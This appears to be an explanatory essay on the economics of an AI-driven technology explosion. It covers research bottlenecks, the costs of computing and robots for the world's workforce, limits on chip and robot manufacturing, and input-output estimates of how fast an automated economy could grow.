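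But AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had worked out over decades, often at great expense. It also mainly predicts a protein's final shape. Experiments can show in more detail how other molecules attach to the protein, which matters for designing drugs. AlphaFold's success is strong evidence that more thinking can replace experiments in fields with a lot of good data and a well-defined question, but weaker evidence for fields where nobody has yet made the measurements.

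The last remedy is to buy more equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect strong incentives to do this, with people moving into experimental work first and robots taking over later. Computing is an example of how fast research capital can grow when demand is strong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow 200-fold in less than four and a half years. They also point out that more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more computers.

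Other laboratory equipment has no record of growth comparable to computing's. World research spending grew by only 4.9% a year between 2015 and 2023, and at that rate a 200-fold rise would take about 110 years. Even in computing, rapid growth may not lead to more large experiments, because each experiment may also get larger.

### The tenfold allowance for physical limits

To cover the remaining obstacles, MacAskill and Moorhouse round the required rise in thinking up to 1,000-fold and then multiply it by ten. The resulting 10,000-fold rise is still only one-thousandth of the rise in their conservative scenario.

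They support this allowance with a version of the function in which the elasticity is 1. They use American data on the labour share of research costs to set thinking's share at 70%, which leaves 30% for physical labour and capital. With the physical inputs fixed, thinking has to rise by a factor of 600^(1/0.7), or about 9,300, to have the same effect as a 600-fold rise in both thinking and physical inputs. So 10,000 is a reasonable allowance if the elasticity is 1.

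The projections' huge margin of thinking gives almost no protection if the elasticity is below about 0.85, because the shortage is then of something other than thinking. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, raising thinking from 1,000 to 10,000 times today's level increases effective effort only from 2.994 to 2.9994 times today's level. Even the full ten-million-fold rise in thinking leaves effective effort just under three times as high as today.

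MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that AI researchers would have advantages beyond their numbers. An AI could be expert in many fields at once and could work on one problem for the equivalent of thousands of human lifetimes. They give general relativity as an example of a great advance that came more from mathematics and thought experiments than from collecting data. But physicists still needed observations, such as those of the 1919 solar eclipse, to test the theory.

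### Experiments that can't be sped up

Spending more on equipment doesn't always produce results faster. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill gave the example of studying how diet affects life expectancy. An ideal trial would take about 70 years, because researchers would have to follow people from early life to old age. He also mentioned drugs, which need human trials and then regulatory approval, and the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that took a long time to build.

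Running trials in parallel can save some time. If AI invented a thousand promising drugs, a thousand trials could start in the same year, given enough patients and doctors. Parallel trials help less when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. Suppose a disease develops so slowly that each trial takes five years. A decade then allows only two rounds of trials, compared with 20 in a century. Researchers could test ten times as many treatments in each round, but they would have to choose them without knowing what the other 18 rounds would have shown.

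Better predictions could shorten the wait for experimental results. A blood test that reliably showed after six months whether a drug would work after five years would allow ten times as many rounds of trials in the same period. But researchers would first have to show that the test was reliable, and for a new kind of treatment that may take a five-year trial.

MacAskill and Moorhouse explore this problem in a footnote, using a suggestion from the economist Philip Trammell. Suppose AI researchers first do the tasks that are easy to split up, so that the work left over consists more and more of waiting for one result before starting the next experiment. The pace of progress might then rise only with the logarithm of research effort:

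growth rate of technology = θ × ln(S)

Here S is research effort and θ is a constant. MacAskill and Moorhouse choose the units of S so that a 1% rise in effort speeds up progress by 0.75% today, as in their main model. Productivity growth starts at 1.5% a year, and each tenfold rise in effort adds about 2.6 percentage points. A ten-million-fold rise in effort therefore brings growth to 19.6% a year, which is about 13 times today's pace and only a little above the tenfold speedup they are looking for.

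This calculation also leaves out the "fishing out" effect, in which discoveries get harder to make. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that under these assumptions "the case no longer seems clear". The case is weaker still because the pace would rise gradually. If effort rises by the same factor every year, the pace climbs evenly from today's level to 13 times that level. It averages about seven times today's pace, so the decade would bring about 70 years of progress, before subtracting the effect of fishing out. The aggressive scenario, with a hundred-trillion-fold rise in effort, would still bring more than a century of progress by this formula, at an average of about 13 times today's pace before fishing out.

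The logarithmic formula is only one guess at how waiting might limit research, and it may be too pessimistic for mathematics and too optimistic for medicine. But it shows that changing the function can eliminate the conservative scenario's apparent margin of more than 16,000, even with the same supply of thinking.

### How hard particular technologies are to develop

*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, raises a more basic doubt. Some forecasters expect molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft travelling near the speed of light within a year or two of automated AI research. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AI will improve very quickly once it automates its own research. But it argues that the forecast also depends on an assumption almost nobody has checked, which is that a shortage of highly skilled workers is the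 main thing holding such technologies back.

The objection also applies to the calculations above, because capital's share and the elasticity are averages over many kinds of research. A particular technology may need far more equipment, or many more rounds of testing, than average. Epoch AI also warns that measures such as world output may be a poor guide to when a particular technology will arrive.

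Epoch AI proposes picking one technology and defining it exactly, stating what the AI systems can do and what physical tools they have, and then estimating the time and resources they would need to build it. It argues that estimates for AI at the level of top human experts would be useful even if nobody can predict what a superintelligent AI would invent. If a billion such expert-level systems could build something within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, the disagreement would narrow to what greater intelligence would add.

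Engineers have sometimes made good estimates of this kind long before anyone could build the machine. In 1903 the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that rockets burning liquid fuel could reach the speeds needed for space travel, while gunpowder rockets could not. Epoch AI offers this as evidence that careful analysis can identify a workable design decades ahead, but admits that it chose its examples from predictions that succeeded. No rocket reached space until 41 years after Tsiolkovsky's calculation, when engineers had built and tested a long series of engines, many of which failed.

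## What an AI and robot workforce would cost

The physical capital for a technology explosion would include computers to run AI researchers and robots for automated factories and building sites, as well as laboratories and instruments. Multiplying the cost of replacing one worker by 3.5 billion, the number of workers in the world, gives an estimate of what the computers and robots would cost.

This assumes software that can do any mental job and control a robot as well as people control their own bodies. No such software exists today. The computers would come before the robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse start their ten-year period when AI can do almost all of the thinking in research, which requires few robots.

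### Computing for one worker

Nobody knows how much computing power it takes to do all of a person's mental work, because nobody has built a system that does it, but the human brain offers a rough guide. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) draws on consultations with more than 30 experts and compares several ways of estimating the answer in FLOP/s, or basic arithmetic operations per second.

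Carlsmith gives most weight to estimates of the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what they do, which range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Another method starts with the computing that artificial systems use to imitate part of the brain, such as some of the visual system, and scales it up to the whole brain. A third uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit. Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He adds that the science is far from settled.

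A server with eight H100s, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, has a peak speed of about 30 × 10^15 FLOP/s. It costs roughly $275,000, and the building, cooling, power supply and networking bring the total to about $425,000. On Carlsmith's central estimate, one server matches 30 brains. Employees work about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, but a server can run all the time, so it could do the work of about 130 employees. That makes the capital cost about $3,300 per worker.

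Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly cost of renting AI chips has since risen, by about 30% in the first months of 2026. If server prices rose by the same percentage, the cost per worker would be about $4,300.

A larger problem is that real workloads don't reach a chip's peak speed. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, but Carlsmith's estimate assumes that memory and communication are always adequate. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* assumes that chips running AI models achieve only 5% to 30% of their peak. At 30%, a server would replace 39 workers at about $11,000 each. At 5%, it would replace six or seven, at about $65,000 each.

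### What current AI systems use

Existing AI systems allow a more direct check, at least for work they can already do. Epoch AI found that GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, typically used 100,000 to a million tokens (pieces of words) on a software task that would take a person an hour. Each token took an estimated 100 to 600 billion operations, so an hour's work took 10^16 to 6 × 10^17 operations. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform 3.6 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so GPT-5 used 6 to 360 times less computing than the brain estimate implies.

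Epoch AI combined this evidence with a second method, based on how fast people think in words. It estimated that the chips OpenAI used to run its models, equivalent to about 480,000 H100s, could do the work of 7 million people. That is about 117 workers for every eight H100s, which is close to 130.

The close match is partly luck, because two effects happen to cancel. Real chips run far below their peak speed, which lowers the number of workers per server, but GPT-5 uses less computing per task than the brain estimate implies, which raises it. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval is also very wide, from 400,000 to 300 million workers, or 7 to 5,000 for every eight chips.

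Milkweed informally estimates in *Compute as People* that one H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour. At that rate, eight chips running day and night would replace about 70 workers, at about $6,100 per worker.

Both estimates cover only tasks that AI systems can already do. Harder work may take much more computing, especially if the first systems to match top experts do so by reasoning at great length about each problem. But developers keep making their systems more efficient. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. That forecast depends on large efficiency gains that may not happen.

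The prices customers pay are another check on the capital cost of $3,300. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 did an hour's worth of software work for $1 to $10, while an engineer might earn $50 to $100. At 2,000 hours a year, the AI would cost $2,000 to $20,000. This is a yearly price that includes electricity and the seller's other costs, so it isn't directly comparable with the capital cost, but it suggests that the $3,300 isn't wildly wrong for this kind of work.

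### A robot for physical work

Physical jobs also require a robot body. A robot that ran nearly all day, with some time for charging and repairs, could do the work of about four people. If the body costs $30,000, that comes to $7,500 per worker. The AI controlling it would run in a data centre, so computing adds the same $3,300 as for an office worker, bringing the total to about $10,800.

Most humanoid robots now cost more than $30,000. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) puts the cost of making one at $30,000 to $150,000 and uses $100,000 in its calculations. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* also uses about $100,000. At that price, the robot's body alone costs $25,000 per worker replaced.

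Mass production would probably make robots cheaper. Todd assumes the cost falls 20% each time production doubles, a middle value in the 5% to 40% range seen across industries. At that rate, increasing production from 10,000 robots a year to about 400,000 would bring the cost of each down to $30,000. If the cost fell only 5% per doubling, a robot would still cost about $60,000 after a thousandfold increase in production.

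Four-legged robots have already become much cheaper. The Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) finds that Chinese manufacturers have undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, with basic models selling for about $1,600. But these robots are simpler than humanoids and don't have hands.

The estimate that one robot would do the work of four people is also uncertain. Forethought uses six, because it expects a robot to work three times as many hours as a person and to be twice as productive per hour. A $100,000 robot that replaced six American manual workers, each earning $40,000 a year, would pay for itself in about five months. The saving would be much smaller in countries where manual workers earn a few thousand dollars a year, so companies there would have less reason to buy robots even if the world could afford them.

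### The bill for the whole world

The next table is a rough calculation, not a published estimate. It assumes that all 3.5 billion workers need computing and that half of them need a robot body. Percentages are shares of one year's world output, taken as $128 trillion.

| Equipment | Central costs | Costs ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for 3.5 billion workers | $11 trillion (9%) | $114 trillion (89%) |
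| Robots to replace 1.75 billion workers | $13 trillion (10%) | $131 trillion (103%) |
| Total | $25 trillion (19%) | $246 trillion (192%) |

Under the central cost estimates, the whole workforce would cost about a fifth of one year's output, or about 2% of today's output a year if spread over ten years. That is about a tenth of the estimated cost of the coming century's research equipment, which was 18% of output a year for ten years.

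Computers and robots wear out faster than buildings, so they would need frequent replacement. If they lasted five years, replacing them would cost about $5 trillion a year, or 4% of today's world output. If they were ten times as expensive, replacement would take 38% of output, more than the world now invests in everything. In that case, the economy would have to grow a great deal before it could maintain a fully automated workforce.

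A technology explosion could begin without automating the whole workforce. Suppose the world has ten million researchers and the explosion requires 600 times as much research effort. Computing for the equivalent of six billion researchers would cost about $20 trillion at the central cost estimate. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario includes a 10,000-fold gain from algorithms, and even a small part of that gain would make the computing cheap. Laboratories would still need equipment.

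### How the brain estimate changes the bill

Carlsmith's main range spans four orders of magnitude, and the cost of computing rises in proportion to the estimate used. This table assumes the same $425,000 server, running at its peak speed.

| Computing power that matches a brain | Workers per server | Cost per worker | Computing for 3.5 billion workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 13,000 | $33 | $0.1 trillion (0.1% of a year's output) |
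| 10^14 FLOP/s | 1,300 | $330 | $1.1 trillion (0.9%) |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 130 | $3,300 | $11 trillion (9%) |
| 10^16 FLOP/s | 13 | $33,000 | $114 trillion (89%) |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 1.3 | $330,000 | $1,140 trillion (about nine years' output) |

Computing for everyone would cost less than a month of the world's research spending at the low end of the range, and more than today's economy could afford at the high end. If chips ran at 5% to 30% of their peak performance, every figure would rise 3-fold to 20-fold, and the central estimate could be anywhere from $38 trillion to $229 trillion.

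The top of the range may be too pessimistic. Carlsmith asks how much computing would be enough to match the brain, but an AI system might do the same work more efficiently, as GPT-5 seems to on some software tasks. He also finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger than those for higher ones.

Computing is getting cheaper too. In 2020, Carlsmith noted that a chip with about 10^14 FLOP/s cost about $10,000, so matching one brain on his central estimate would have taken $100,000 of chips. The same computing power in an H100 server takes about $9,000 of hardware, although part of the improvement comes from using less precise arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that the cost-effectiveness of AI chips usually improves by about 30% a year. Ten more years at that rate would cut costs about 14-fold, and the most expensive case in the table would fall from nine years of output to about eight months.

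The economics of automating research depend less on how much computing power it takes to match the brain than the economics of automating all work do. American businesses spend about $339,000 a year per R&D employee, roughly two thirds of it on pay. Even if matching the brain takes 10^17 FLOP/s, an AI researcher running on $330,000 of equipment would recover its cost in about a year and a half. Using the same equipment to replace a shop assistant would be very uneconomical. If the computing requirement turns out to be at the high end, companies would probably automate research and other highly paid work long before the rest of the economy.

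### Whether chip plants could keep up

On the central estimate, computing for the world's workforce would take about 27 million servers, or 215 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that the total had tripled during that year. If the total kept tripling every year, it would reach 215 million in early 2028. If the workforce needed ten times as many chips, reaching that number would take about two more years.

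The chips would need a lot of electricity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that 15 million H100 equivalents use more than 10 gigawatts, about twice as much as New York City. At that rate, 215 million would use more than 140 gigawatts, nearly 30 times as much as the city.

But tripling every year will be hard to sustain. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already close to 1% of world output, and Epoch AI argues that much faster growth would be possible only if AI began to transform the economy. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that computing could keep growing on trend until 2030, but lists shortages of chips and energy as possible causes of a slowdown.

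Capacity to make advanced chips is growing far more slowly than the stock of AI computing. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by an engineer at a Samsung chip plant, cites an industry forecast that capacity for the most advanced chips will grow 14% a year, which would double it about every five years. AI computing can grow faster for a while because AI companies buy capacity that would otherwise have made chips for phones and laptops, and because each generation of chips is more powerful. The shift away from phones and laptops can continue only until AI uses all of the world's advanced chip capacity.

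The engineer considers what would happen if AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed. In his or her view, annual growth in advanced chip capacity would rise only from 14% to about 17% or 18% over the next two to three years, even with capable humanoid robots. The main reasons are physical:

- A leading-edge plant costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build.
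- Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Each costs about $300 million, and customers wait 12 to 18 months for delivery.
- A silicon wafer can take months to pass through thousands of processing steps. Engineers have to run many real wafers to find out why some chips fail, because simulations can't predict all the defects.
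- Robots would add little inside the plants, which are already automated apart from maintenance and repairs.

This is useful first-hand evidence, but the engineer says the growth figure is a guess. It also covers only two or three years, while a technology explosion has ten. A slow process can still produce a lot. If each wafer takes three months to finish, the first chips are delayed by three months, but a plant can process many wafers at once, and an economy with enough workers and machines can build many plants at once.

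Lithography machines are harder to multiply. The engineer gives ASML's output as about 65 EUV machines a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another. The yearly figure seems more likely, because Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argued in an interview covered by Longport that production of fewer than 100 a year could cap AI computing after 2028. ASML plans to raise its capacity for its main EUV machines by about 30% in 2027, according to Capital Regime Intelligence's *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*. The number of machines in use would grow more slowly than that.

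The world could afford ten times as many of ASML's machines. Sixty-five machines at $300 million each cost about $20 billion, so ten times as many would cost about $200 billion, which is less than 0.2% of world output. But ASML's suppliers don't have the capacity to make ten times as many precision parts, and they would need years to build it.

Researchers disagree about how much this would slow an automated economy. Some think advanced chips are the likeliest bottleneck, because doubling such a complicated industry every year may be impossible at any price. They add that chips might not become the bottleneck until after the fourth doubling. Others reply that chips are a small part of physical capital, so an economy could devote far more resources to them and start many plants early to make up for the long wait. It might also use older chips, which don't need EUV machines, wherever it could.

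Part of the disagreement is about timing. An economy organised for rapid growth could plan its chip plants years ahead, but today's economy would have to start with the few suppliers it has. Chips therefore seem more likely to delay automation in its first few years than to prevent it for a decade, unless AI needs far more computing per worker than the central estimate.

The chip market in 2026 already shows how shortages can spread. Signal Hub's *Semiconductors & Advanced Manufacturing* (2026) puts world chip sales at $298.5 billion in the first quarter, 79% more than a year earlier. If chips make up half the cost of a data centre, computing for the world's workforce would include about $5.7 trillion worth of chips, nearly five years of total chip sales at the first-quarter rate.

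Much of the growth in sales may come from higher prices. In Fireside Alpha's *Battle for the AI Data Center*, the chip analyst Stacy Rasgon says that memory prices are roughly doubling every quarter. He describes a shortage that began with AI processors and then spread to memory, chipmaking tools, networking equipment and even ordinary processors. During such a shortage, extra spending partly raises prices, so an estimate at today's prices may understate what a sudden expansion would cost.

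### How quickly factories could make robots

Doing the work of half the world's workers would take about 440 million robots. The world made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to Denain and Rivière. Production has been doubling every six months, but most buyers want them for research or marketing because the robots can't yet do much useful work.

Manufacturers' targets are a poor guide to future output. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that Agility Robotics expected to ship "hundreds" of robots in 2025 from a factory that can build more than 10,000 a year. Denain and Rivière estimate that the factory currently builds 150 to 500 a year.

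They ask what would happen if, at the end of 2027, robots suddenly became useful enough to create enormous demand. They think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

Factories are one constraint, since making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's Texas factory. Building a plant could take six to nine months in China, but would usually take two years or more in Western countries. Converting an existing American car factory could take six to ten months. Staffing is a smaller problem, since the plants would need only about 40,000 construction workers to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them.

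The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slower, stronger movement of a joint. A humanoid contains 20 to 40 of them. If robot makers bought the world's entire annual supply, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids. Denain and Rivière expect a surge in demand to raise reducer production 10-fold to 30-fold by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million robots a year. Reducers are easier to make than chips and don't need clean rooms. But robots with very dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers, which would reduce the number that could be built.

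At a steady 10 million a year, it would take 44 years to make 440 million robots. The actual time depends on how long production keeps growing. In the wars and other emergencies that Denain and Rivière studied, sudden demand multiplied the annual growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. American production of fighter planes, for example, had been growing 1.25-fold a year, and this rose to 2.8-fold in the Second World War. Denain and Rivière calculate that a similar boost would make the output of established kinds of robot double every 10 to 16 months.

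If humanoid production reached 10 million a year at the end of 2030 and then kept doubling at that pace, factories would have made 440 million robots four to six years later. That is seven to nine years after the surge in demand began, just within a decade. Factories would have to sustain wartime growth rates for longer than most wars last, and by the end they would be making several hundred million robots a year.

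Not every job requires a humanoid. A self-driving van can replace a delivery driver, and factories already buy about 570,000 robotic arms a year. Denain and Rivière also assume that human engineers and workers run the whole expansion, and they don't account for robots building more robots. If robots could build factories and make their own parts, production could grow faster than they estimate.

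## How fast an automated economy could reproduce its capital

If robots could build and run factories, firms would no longer have to find a worker for every new machine. Growth would then depend mainly on how quickly existing capital could produce more capital.

### The ceiling for average capital

The accounting identity for the growth of capital gives a ceiling on its growth rate. With a capital-output ratio of 3 and 5% depreciation, as assumed earlier, capital grows by 3.7% a year if the world invests 26% of its output. If the world invested all of its output, capital would grow by 100% ÷ 3 − 5%, or 28% a year.

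That 28% ceiling is just short of the 30% a year that counts as explosive growth. If new machines start work at once and help make more machines within the same year, compounding raises it to about 33%, slightly above the threshold. But no society can invest everything, because people have to eat. At an investment rate of 80%, capital would grow by about 22% a year. Capital as productive as today's average therefore couldn't sustain explosive growth in practice, even if robots operated all of it.

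Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, gets a much higher figure in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of forum posts. He finds that a fully automated economy using today's production methods could double about once a year.

Much of the difference comes from what Binder counts as capital. The world's stock includes homes, shops and schools, which a self-reproducing industry wouldn't need. The stock in Binder's American data is worth about $34 trillion, of which $7 trillion is public roads, water systems and electric utilities. American output was just under $20 trillion in 2017, so the ratio of capital to output is about 1.7 instead of 3. If this capital wears out at 8% a year, roughly midway between the rates for buildings and equipment, the ceiling rises from 28% to about 50%. Binder gets the rest of the difference by shifting production towards the industries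 that make capital goods and by running plants for more hours.

### A two-sector example

A small made-up economy shows how the method works. It has two industries, one making machines and the other steel, and robots do all the work for free.

- Making a dollar's worth of machines a year takes a dollar's worth of machines in the factory and uses up 50 cents' worth of steel.
- Making a dollar's worth of steel a year takes two dollars' worth of machines in the mill.
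- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

To make $100 billion of machines a year, the factories need $100 billion of machines. They also need $50 billion of steel, and the mills that supply it contain another $100 billion of machines. The total stock is $200 billion. Of the year's new machines, $20 billion replace worn-out ones and $80 billion are extra, so the stock grows by 80 ÷ 200, or 40% a year. In one line:

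growth = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5 × 2) − 0.1 = 0.4

A calculation that counted only the machine factories would give a rate of 1 ÷ 1 − 0.1, or 90% a year. The method follows the whole supply chain because including the mills that supply those factories more than halves that rate.

If the economy also has $200 billion of houses, which yield $20 billion of rent a year and wear out at 2%, total output is $120 billion. Steel isn't counted separately because the price of the machines already includes it. Capital is $400 billion and depreciation is $24 billion, so the aggregate ceiling is (120 − 24) ÷ 400, or 24%. But the machines and mills can still grow at 40%, because producing them doesn't require houses. The aggregate formula understates how fast they can grow because it averages them with capital that produces no machines.

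Running plants longer would also speed up growth. If factories and mills worked 50% more hours, the same machines would produce 50% more, and growth would rise from 40% to 65%, or to 60% if the machines also wore out 50% faster.

### From two industries to 398

Governments publish the data for a real version of this calculation in input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he came within a couple of percentage points, as Binder (2026) recounts in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. The projection was accurate for an economy that kept roughly the same structure, but Binder applies the method to one that would look very different.

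His main calculation uses the American tables for 2017, the most recent detailed set, with 398 industries. If the economy invests everything it doesn't use up, the balance is:

x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

- x is a list of each industry's yearly output.
- A contains the goods each industry uses up per dollar of output, like the steel in the example.
- B contains the capital goods each industry must hold per dollar of yearly output.
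- D contains the capital goods each industry needs each year to replace worn-out ones.
- g is the growth rate, which is the same for every industry.

Every product therefore becomes part of another product, replaces something worn out, or adds to the capital stock, and nothing goes to consumers. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a standard result about matrices without negative entries, guarantees a single highest value of g and a particular mix of industries that achieves it. This maximum growth rate is the fastest that the economy's capital can reproduce itself. It is also called the von Neumann rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to find it.

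Binder replaces wages with the cost of robots and computing by adding two industries, robot manufacturing and data centres. Every other industry buys from them in proportion to the labour it used to employ.

### The maximum growth rates

The table shows how the maximum growth rate falls as Binder adds each cost. The rates are continuously compounded, so 0.69 would mean doubling every year.

| Costs included | Current plant use | Full production | Emergency use | Every hour of the week |
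|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Plus robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Plus construction lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

"Full production" means that every machine runs throughout a plant's existing shifts. "Emergency use" means running plants day and night, as in a war, with pauses for maintenance and cooling. Binder expects robots to do somewhat better than emergency use, because they could change tools and make repairs faster than human crews. The last column assumes no downtime, which no real plant could achieve.

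At current plant use, the rate of 0.56 means a doubling every 15 months. Emergency use raises the rate to 0.79, a doubling in under 11 months. Construction lags and costlier mining then lower it to 0.59, a doubling every 14 months, or 80% growth from one year to the next.

Wear adds a small uncertainty to these estimates. The official depreciation rates are calculated as if a machine lasts the same number of years however hard a factory works it. If wear instead rose in proportion to output, the emergency rate would fall by about 2.5 percentage points and the round-the-clock rate by about nine points.

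The cost of replacing workers matters more, but not enough to change the overall result. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and each worker's job took ten times as much computing, the emergency rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 before allowing for mining and lags. Even then, the robots and computers would be only part of the capital that an industrial economy has to reproduce.

The economy that reaches these rates would look very unlike today's.

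| Industry | Share of US output today | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robot manufacturing | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

The first six industries go from about a tenth of output to more than 60%. Binder warns against reading the shares too literally, because they use today's prices, which would change a great deal. But the shift toward these industries is clear. Machinery's share would have to rise about 16-fold, and until it did, the economy would grow more slowly than the maximum. The rates in the earlier table apply only after this conversion, which would take years.

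Once they did apply, research equipment would take a much smaller share of output. In the earlier estimate of a compressed century, physical research spending reached 58% of today's output by the end of the decade. An economy growing at 0.59 a year would be eight times as large after three and a half years, and the same spending would then take about 7% of its output. The most demanding case, a 200-fold rise in research equipment, would take nine years if laboratories grew only as fast as the rest of the economy. They could grow faster, since they would be a small part of it. Any output that went to consumers would slow all of this.

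### Ores and fuels

Rapid growth would force mining companies to use poorer deposits, which need more equipment per tonne. Copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% now. Binder estimates that mining a tonne of copper would take about twice as much capital as it does now if the economy were five times today's size, and more than three times as much if it were ten times today's size. Beyond that point, most of the remaining copper may be in ordinary rock, where extracting it would take at least 100 times as much energy.

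This would hardly affect the growth rate, because metal mining is a small part of the economy. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much capital per tonne, the emergency rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75. Steel is the main metal in a fast-growing economy, and iron ore is plentiful. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring and motors, though this would make them somewhat bulkier.

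Fuel is a bigger obstacle. People have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. If oil and gas extraction needed 20 times as much capital, the emergency rate would fall to 0.23. There is enough coal for far more growth, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate.

An economy that gave up fossil fuels would need much more capital to generate its electricity. At the costs projected for 2030, Binder's emergency rate falls to 0.50 with nuclear power and to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. One reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little to make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed, so 0.45 is probably too high.

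These figures also suggest that 0.59 is too high. That estimate accounts for poorer ores and the switch from fossil fuels by doubling the capital that mining needs, which lowers the emergency rate only to 0.70 before lags. Binder's more detailed calculations for a fully electrified economy give 0.50 or less, also before lags. With current energy technology, a doubling every 18 months to two years is therefore a better estimate for a clean economy than one every 14 months.

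### Other countries and other production methods

To check whether American industry is unusually good at reproducing itself, Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 OECD countries, using coarser tables with 45 industries. He excluded Ireland, where multinational companies' accounting inflates output, and the United Kingdom, where the capital data look wrong. Results for the other 16 range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54.

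The US rate on this test is also 0.54, compared with 0.61 in the detailed tables. Coarse tables tend to understate the rate because they average together industries that need very different amounts of capital. So the result isn't peculiar to the United States, but it comes entirely from rich countries. Binder couldn't find reliable data for China, but he expects its rate to be somewhat higher because its industries use more labour and less equipment.

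The same reasoning suggests that today's production methods would suit an automated economy poorly. Firms chose them when workers were expensive and capital was cheap. With full automation, robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of the wage, while capital would become very valuable because any machine could instead help to double the economy within a year or so. Binder argues that letting production methods change would make growth considerably faster. His central estimate of the growth rate rises to between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

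The best-supported change is to remove what exists only for people, such as offices, payroll departments and driver's cabs. This raises the emergency rate from about 0.68 to 0.88, after lags but without the allowance for costlier mining. Three further changes bring it to between 1.28 and 1.41:

- Firms run average plants as well as the best ones.
- They build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner.
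- They use more robot workers and less specialised machinery.

An economy that doubled every year would have less reason than today's to make machines durable. It would grow about a billion-fold over a machine's 30-year life, so the machine would be a negligible part of the capital stock for almost all of that time, and paying extra for a long life would be a waste.

Past production methods provide some evidence on how an economy could use less capital. The maximum growth rate for the United States has more than halved since 1947 because firms replaced workers with equipment. A 1947 steel mill with 50 workers and little machinery could suit a robot economy better than a modern mill with five workers and far more machinery. Binder identified 97 industries whose products are similar enough to compare across at least some of the years, and used a computer program to choose the cheapest method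 for each from tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Combined with the earlier changes, this gives rates of up to 1.84.

The higher figures rest on weaker evidence. For example, an AI system, Claude, estimated without measurements how far engineers could cut the cost of each kind of equipment by making it less durable. Older methods are also hard to compare when the products have changed. A rate near 0.9 requires little beyond full automation, while a rate near 1.8 requires several uncertain changes to work well together.

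### Energy with more advanced technology

So far these calculations have used methods that exist now or existed in the past. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asks what better technology could do, but only for energy. It starts from the energy payback time, which is how long a power source takes to generate the energy that went into building it. A solar panel that took 100 megajoules to make and produced 10 megajoules a day would pay back its energy in ten days. An economy that relied on such panels could grow by no more than a tenth per day, however good its other technology was:

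maximum growth rate ≤ 1 ÷ energy payback time

Today's solar power is far from that. When Binder powers the whole economy with current solar panels, the electricity industry takes 1.6 years to reproduce the capital it needs, and the maximum growth rate drops from 1.15 to 0.48. (These rates already leave out equipment that exists only for human workers.)

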